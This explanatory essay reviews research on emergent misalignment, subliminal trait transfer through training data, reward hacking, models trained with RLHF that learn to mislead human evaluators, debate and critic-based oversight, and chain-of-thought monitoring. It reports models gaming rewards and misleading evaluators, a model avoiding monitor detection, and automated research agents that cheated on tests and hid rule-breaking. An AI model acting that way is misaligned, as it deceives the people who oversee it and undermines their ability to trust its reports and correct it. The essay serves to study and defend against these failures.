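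When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on subtly harmful medical answers, its harmful behavior also spread beyond medicine. A doctor could have marked every dangerous recommendation in that training data and still not expected this.

The data fit at least two lessons, "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful", much as the X-ray labels fit both the lung and the hospital's mark. Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn only the first, narrower lesson by penalising it for departing from the original model's answers. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this result.

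That remedy may be wrong for subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving away from the original model strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences. They suggest that such penalties favour simple changes, such as a general love of cats. Developers therefore can't assume that keeping a model close to its original version will protect it from both problems.

It isn't clear how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that larger models were more susceptible. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

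Harmless data can also have unwanted effects. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model with 14 billion weights gave unsafe responses to prompts designed to provoke them. The rate was 40.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to 45.4% after training on insecure code, 47.9% after training on secure code, or 44.9% after training on ordinary instructions with no harmful content. These differences are small, but an expert who approved the secure code and rejected the insecure code would have expected the insecure code to raise the rate more.

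Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this apparent effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and realign it repeatedly. An expert checking whether those answers were correct would have had little reason to measure their length.

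### Knowing where the data came from

A record of where the data came from would help most with subliminal learning. If developers know that a model wrote the data and that it shares a base model with the one they are training, they know the data could pass on a trait even if every item looks harmless. They still wouldn't know which trait to look for.

The record would have to include who selected the data, since logit-linear selection works without model-written text. It would also have to be accurate, and some contractors secretly use chatbots, so a file marked "written by a physician" may contain text written by a model.

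Preferences can sometimes pass between models with different bases. In *phantom transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues described in 2026, a source model that favors, for example, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. Software removes every answer that mentions the United Kingdom, but unrelated models trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference. Feng and colleagues note that later work found subtle traces of the preference in this data, which people and language models can often identify by reading. Careful reading is therefore still worthwhile when the data are ordinary prose.

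The data's origin matters less for emergent misalignment. The security engineer already knows that the code is bad, and a record of who wrote it wouldn't help her predict how broadly training on it will change the model's behavior.

### Testing a trained copy

Training a copy of the model on the data and testing it is the most direct way to see what the data teach. This can reveal both problems, but a small trial can easily miss them.

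A trial on a smaller model may miss a subliminal trait, because the smaller model usually has a different base. It may also be less prone to emergent misalignment. A trial on the same model with less data can miss a trait too. When Feng and colleagues trained all the weights, the preference for cats appeared with 500,000 lists but not with 25,800, so a trial on 5% of the data could have missed it. Small adapters pick up simple preferences from much less data, so a trial with one might give a better warning.

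The system prompt used in the test also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a learner on lists from a source model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the learner as ChatGPT. The learner named the wolf 98% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

Attempts to fix emergent misalignment can also falsely reassure testers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could make a model look safe under ordinary questions, but it still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data. A tester should therefore include questions that closely resemble that data.

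The tester also has to know what to ask, which is difficult if the trait is unknown. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, get around this by comparing several trained copies. They take datasets on different tasks from one source model and fine-tune a separate copy on each. The tasks require different skills, but the hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way. Suppose four copies changed by these amounts:

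| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The average change is mostly skill. Dividing it by the variance, which measures how much the change differs between copies, makes the trait stand out. The real method does this for changes in the model's weights, and it doesn't require specifying in advance which direction corresponds to the trait.

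Egan and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. Removing the direction they found suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. Pushing the model far along the same direction made it mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a tester could discover the trait without already suspecting it. But the method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, and the team tried it on only one model. It also needs several datasets from the same source model, so the tester must know where the data came from.

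### Using the model to read the data

Developers can also look for a hidden trait before training. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would best explain the data. Let $s^*$ be the instruction that the source model received. If the original model receives instruction $s$ instead, its average loss on the source model's answers is

$$L(s) = H + D(s^*, s)$$

$H$ doesn't depend on $s$, and $D$ measures how much the answers differ between the two instructions. $D$ is smallest when $s$ is the true instruction, so in theory the data are enough to identify it.

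There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so the method learns a string of numbers that takes the place of the instruction, then prompts the model to put those numbers into words. The method builds the instruction one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists. An earlier method of this type did so in 7 runs, and none of the seven other methods ever did. One recovered instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats", which a reader can understand without expertise. The method often worked even on data that barely changed the learner under the usual training.

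The recovered text was less reliable when the researchers gave the source model its trait by changing its internal numbers instead of instructing it. The text can also contain invented details. One instruction recovered from the data selected for flattery began with a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated passage about being judgemental about carbs.

Wang and colleagues try to predict a dataset's effect from the model's internal numbers. They average these numbers over the training examples, then add the average to the model's internal numbers while it answers test questions. The table shows how often a model named each preference.

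| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a language model that read the data detected none of these effects. Estimates from the internal numbers were better, but they were far too small for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added numbers and reported the best result, so a developer who didn't know the answer might do worse.

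Looking inside the learner after training can also help, depending on how the source model got its trait. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the words most strongly linked to the change in each learner's internal numbers. When they had steered the source model's internals towards an animal, the words included "Cats" and "Dog". When they had instructed the source model in words, they found unhelpful ones such as "loneliness" and "Question", although those learners had acquired the preference about as strongly or more so.

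There is less evidence on emergent misalignment. Steering with persona vectors can reduce the misalignment, but *An Emergent Mirage* found little sign of a stable internal signature that would reveal it. Zhang and colleagues report that a model's internal numbers before the narrow training gave some indication of which test questions would later get misaligned answers. Developers could use those numbers to choose test questions for a trained copy, including questions far outside the expert's subject.

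## What happens when the work is more than an expert can check?

An expert who reads a dataset before training has a fixed amount to read. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes new attempts throughout the run, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. There may be too many attempts for experts to read, and a single attempt may be too hard to judge in the time they have.

### Five million attempts

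The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, in 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That makes about 5.3 million attempts. An expert who spent ten minutes checking each one would need almost 890,000 hours, or more than 440 years of full-time work.

DeepSeek didn't need her for this, because software could check the answers to its mathematics and programming problems. An expert would still need to check a treatment plan.

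Attempts can also be very long. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a short demonstration run that trained a model on software tasks using only four servers. The median attempt had 29,000 tokens, including the task and the output of every command. If four tokens make about three words and the expert reads 250 words a minute, an attempt of that length takes her almost an hour and a half to read. The model wrote about 17,100 tokens a second and she reads between five and six, so it would take about 3,100 people reading at her speed, without a break, to keep up.

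An expert can skip some of this text, such as tool output. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a run that trained a model to search for information. The average attempt grew from about 54,000 to 62,000 tokens, but 84% of that was tool output. An expert who skips it can't tell whether the model reported its sources correctly.

She could read a random sample instead. In 50 hours, she could spend ten minutes on each of 300 attempts. If the model cheats in 1% of its attempts, she has a 5% chance of seeing no cheating, even though 1% of DeepSeek's run would be 53,000 attempts. A sample from early in the run also can't include habits the model develops later, and a trick that is rare at first can spread quickly if it earns a high reward.

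Developers therefore use models to read the attempts. The system in *SearchArt* (2026) looks for tricks that earn a reward without doing the task, rather than relying on a fixed list that would soon be out of date. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to summarise attempts. One feature showed that an agent was sending duplicate messages, which made sense because each message earned 0.02 points. The agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. But some features that looked helpful made things worse when people used them, so developers need to test such summaries on the people who will read them.

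More accurate models don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves its error rate, the agency still approves 1.5 times as many harmful applications as before. People are also more likely to overlook an error when errors are rare.

### Wrong answers that look right

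An expert may be unable to judge even a single answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test what happens to people's judgement when training rewards a model for answers that people approve of.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the readers had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

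The researchers trained models with about 7 billion weights. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they imitated human approval by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

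People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and source of reward | Misjudged, before training | Misjudged, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
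| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They put in at least as much effort as before the model was trained. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

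The trained models had become better at the things people check. In the reading task, their arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. Their wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, even though training had never used those tests. The programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely on tests even more.

The reward was mainly at fault. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people much less. Inspecting the model's internals didn't help. A probe that detected deliberately planted programming flaws almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these programs.

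The experiment used small models, two tasks and tight time limits. A cardiologist with an afternoon for the task would probably catch more mistakes than a reader with three minutes, but many contractors describe shrinking deadlines, which bring experts' working conditions closer to those of the experiment.

Later work has found similar problems with automated judges. DeepSeek found that training R1 too much on a reward model's preferences could lead it to exploit that model, so the company used those preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which the overseer succeeded less often as the model it was checking grew stronger.

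### Critics, debates and checkable parts

Researchers mainly respond that other models can help the expert. The simplest helper is a *critic*, a model that points out possible errors in an answer. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Critics may therefore improve as answers get harder to check, though not necessarily at the same pace.

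A critic can also be wrong, and an expert may not be able to tell. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. The method relies on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to expose.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, in which the participants had no expertise. In the debate group, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In another group, people questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

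| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant but smaller than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group's accuracy began well below 50%. A debate that merely confused the judges would have moved their accuracy towards 50%, which accounts for about half of the gain. After the debate, the judges were still wrong four times out of ten.

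The single adviser gave no benefit. This setup resembles a common arrangement in which an expert reads one model's answer and the model's defence of it. A doctor might do better if she also saw the best case against the answer, especially if she already leans towards accepting it.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 that used debate to train models. In one, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, a weaker AI judge helped models improve at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

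Helpers can also break a judgement into parts that are easy to check. Two models might disagree about whether a drug is safe for a patient because they disagree about her kidney function. A doctor who couldn't easily settle the whole argument could look up her kidney test result. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

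*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to divide real legal work into parts that an expert can check. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court in Los Angeles has to check the creditor's papers before it rules. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers built an assistant that divides the review into legal requirements, such as suing within the time limit. For each one, it gives a verdict and highlights the supporting passage in the original file.

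Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes per case. They used the assistant in half of the 408 reviews. With it, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The assistant helped most where the answer was hard to find in the papers. For example, accuracy on the balance owed rose from 86% to 95%. It made almost no difference to accuracy in comparing the amount requested with the original complaint, which only requires reading two known documents.

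This is stronger evidence for assistance than the debate experiment, because the participants had relevant training and the cases were real. But they were reviewing documents rather than training a model, and they could check each fact by finding it in the file, which a radiologist can't do with a faint shadow.

### When the helper's mistakes become the expert's

The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but adopted others, including some on requirements that students without the assistant got right. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

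Suppose a model's answers contain 100 mistakes. A doctor working alone would catch 70, and a critic would catch 80. If they tend to miss different mistakes, and the doctor still reads everything, about 6 get past both. If she reads only the passages the critic flags, at least 20 get through. She now shares responsibility for those 20, because the record shows that a doctor approved the answers, and they will be used in training as good examples.

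Citations don't fully solve this. A highlighted date shows that the date is in the file, but the expert would have to search the other 54 pages to rule out a conflicting one, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The problem is worse if the critic and the model it checks learned from similar data, because both may have learned the same error. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that adding a third model to check the critic doesn't remove the need for a person, since somebody has to verify that check too.

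### Written reasoning as a view into the model

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Experts can use this *chain of thought* to examine the model without a heatmap or list of features. If a model writes, "There is a chest drain, so this is probably a pneumothorax", a radiologist can see the confounder at once, even if the diagnosis is right.

The text a language model writes can also be part of its computation. The model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so it can use its earlier text as notes and build on a result it wrote 1,000 tokens before. When a problem is too long to solve without notes, reading them should show something about how the model solved it. OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce bad behaviour in its models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need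 to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

But a model also does a lot of computation between tokens, and none of it has to appear in the text. The model could base its diagnosis on the drain and then write a plausible paragraph about the edge of the lung. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that models' explanations of their answers don't always match their underlying reasoning.

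Training may not reward a model for making its reasoning readable. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format and put no constraint on the reasoning between the required markers. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

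Rewarding a model for a chain of thought that looks sensible is riskier than rewarding it for writing the chain in English. The model may learn to write reasoning that graders like while it computes something else, which is why this raises the same dispute as training on a probe.

An expert can test whether the model's answer depends on its chain of reasoning. She could change "normal kidney function" to "poor kidney function" in the chain and let the model continue from there. If the recommended dose stays the same when it should fall, the dose probably doesn't depend on that step. She could also cover the chest drain on the X-ray. If the diagnosis changes and the original chain never mentioned the drain, the chain left out something that affected the diagnosis.

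Monitoring can also get harder from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

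OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found Astra generally less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the monitors rely on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain could also lead to fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

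Future model designs could make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about *looped* models, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they didn't necessarily blame the loops for making Astra harder to monitor.

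### Models that correct other models' training

In all these arrangements, a person still judges the learner's work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, went further by having AI agents design the corrections. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, looked at the model's scores and tried again.

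Three to five tests measured each kind of behaviour. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore scored 0.75. The researchers combined the tests by multiplying the $n$ shares together and taking the $n$th root, so a method got zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

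The best-scoring method for each behaviour also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents could see their scores on only one test, the resulting method didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so it was affordable to have agents try many more methods.

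Some agents also tried to cheat. Monitoring caught this in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid that they had broken a rule. The true rate could be higher, since another copy of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked the agents' code.

The study is good evidence that agents can correct a problem that people already know how to measure. It doesn't show that they could correct the problem Wen and colleagues found, where the evaluators accept wrong answers. An agent that improved a model's score with those evaluators might only make the model more convincing.

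### Goals, disputes and samples

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The study's human researchers specialised in AI safety, but domain experts would do much of the work of building the tests. To test whether a model hides uncertainty, for example, someone has to decide how uncertain a good doctor would be. If the test rewards every expression of doubt, agents may produce a model that won't commit to a diagnosis even in a clear case of appendicitis.

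Experts also have to decide what a correction must not damage. The agents' methods had to preserve the model's general knowledge and school mathematics, but a model could pass both checks and still become worse at choosing drug doses, which a doctor would know to test for.

It also makes sense for experts to review disputed cases, but there may be too many. If two critics disagreed about only 1% of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts, ten minutes on each would still take almost 9,000 hours. Software would have to group the disputes that depend on the same question, so that one ruling could settle many. On the hardest questions, it may help to ask several experts. In the debate experiment, combining people's separate votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised group accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debates with one another instead didn't improve people's accuracy.

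An expert who sees only disputed cases will never find the mistakes that all the models share, so she also needs a random sample of the cases where they agree. If she checks 150 of these and finds nothing wrong, the error rate among them is probably below 2%, provided she would have recognised an error, which depends on having enough time. Doubling the number of three-minute reviews would make the estimate look more precise, but reviewers would still accept the same convincing mistakes.
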